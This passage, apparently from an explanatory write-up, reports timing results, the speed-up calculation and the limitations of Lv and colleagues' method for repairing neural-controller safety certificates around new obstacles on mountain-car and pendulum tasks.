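| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 86 s |

Full retraining failed on every task from the second obstacle onwards. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 comes from the three cases where retraining succeeded (about 22, 26 and 3.5). Later repairs were faster because they started from the previous repaired certificate and usually needed only the first stage. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

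On the mountain-car and pendulum tasks, no repair worked with a box 40% smaller than the default, and a box 40% larger required retraining inside it. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle. They also note that changing only the last layer may not be flexible enough for more complex problems.

The robot needs a safe way to wait while the repair runs, and the repair for the pendulum's first obstacle took more than 15 minutes. The method also requires the equations of motion and the position of the obstacle, and it assumes that only the unsafe states have changed. In the wet-road example, the whole certificate could be wrong, and a repair inside one box would not be enough.
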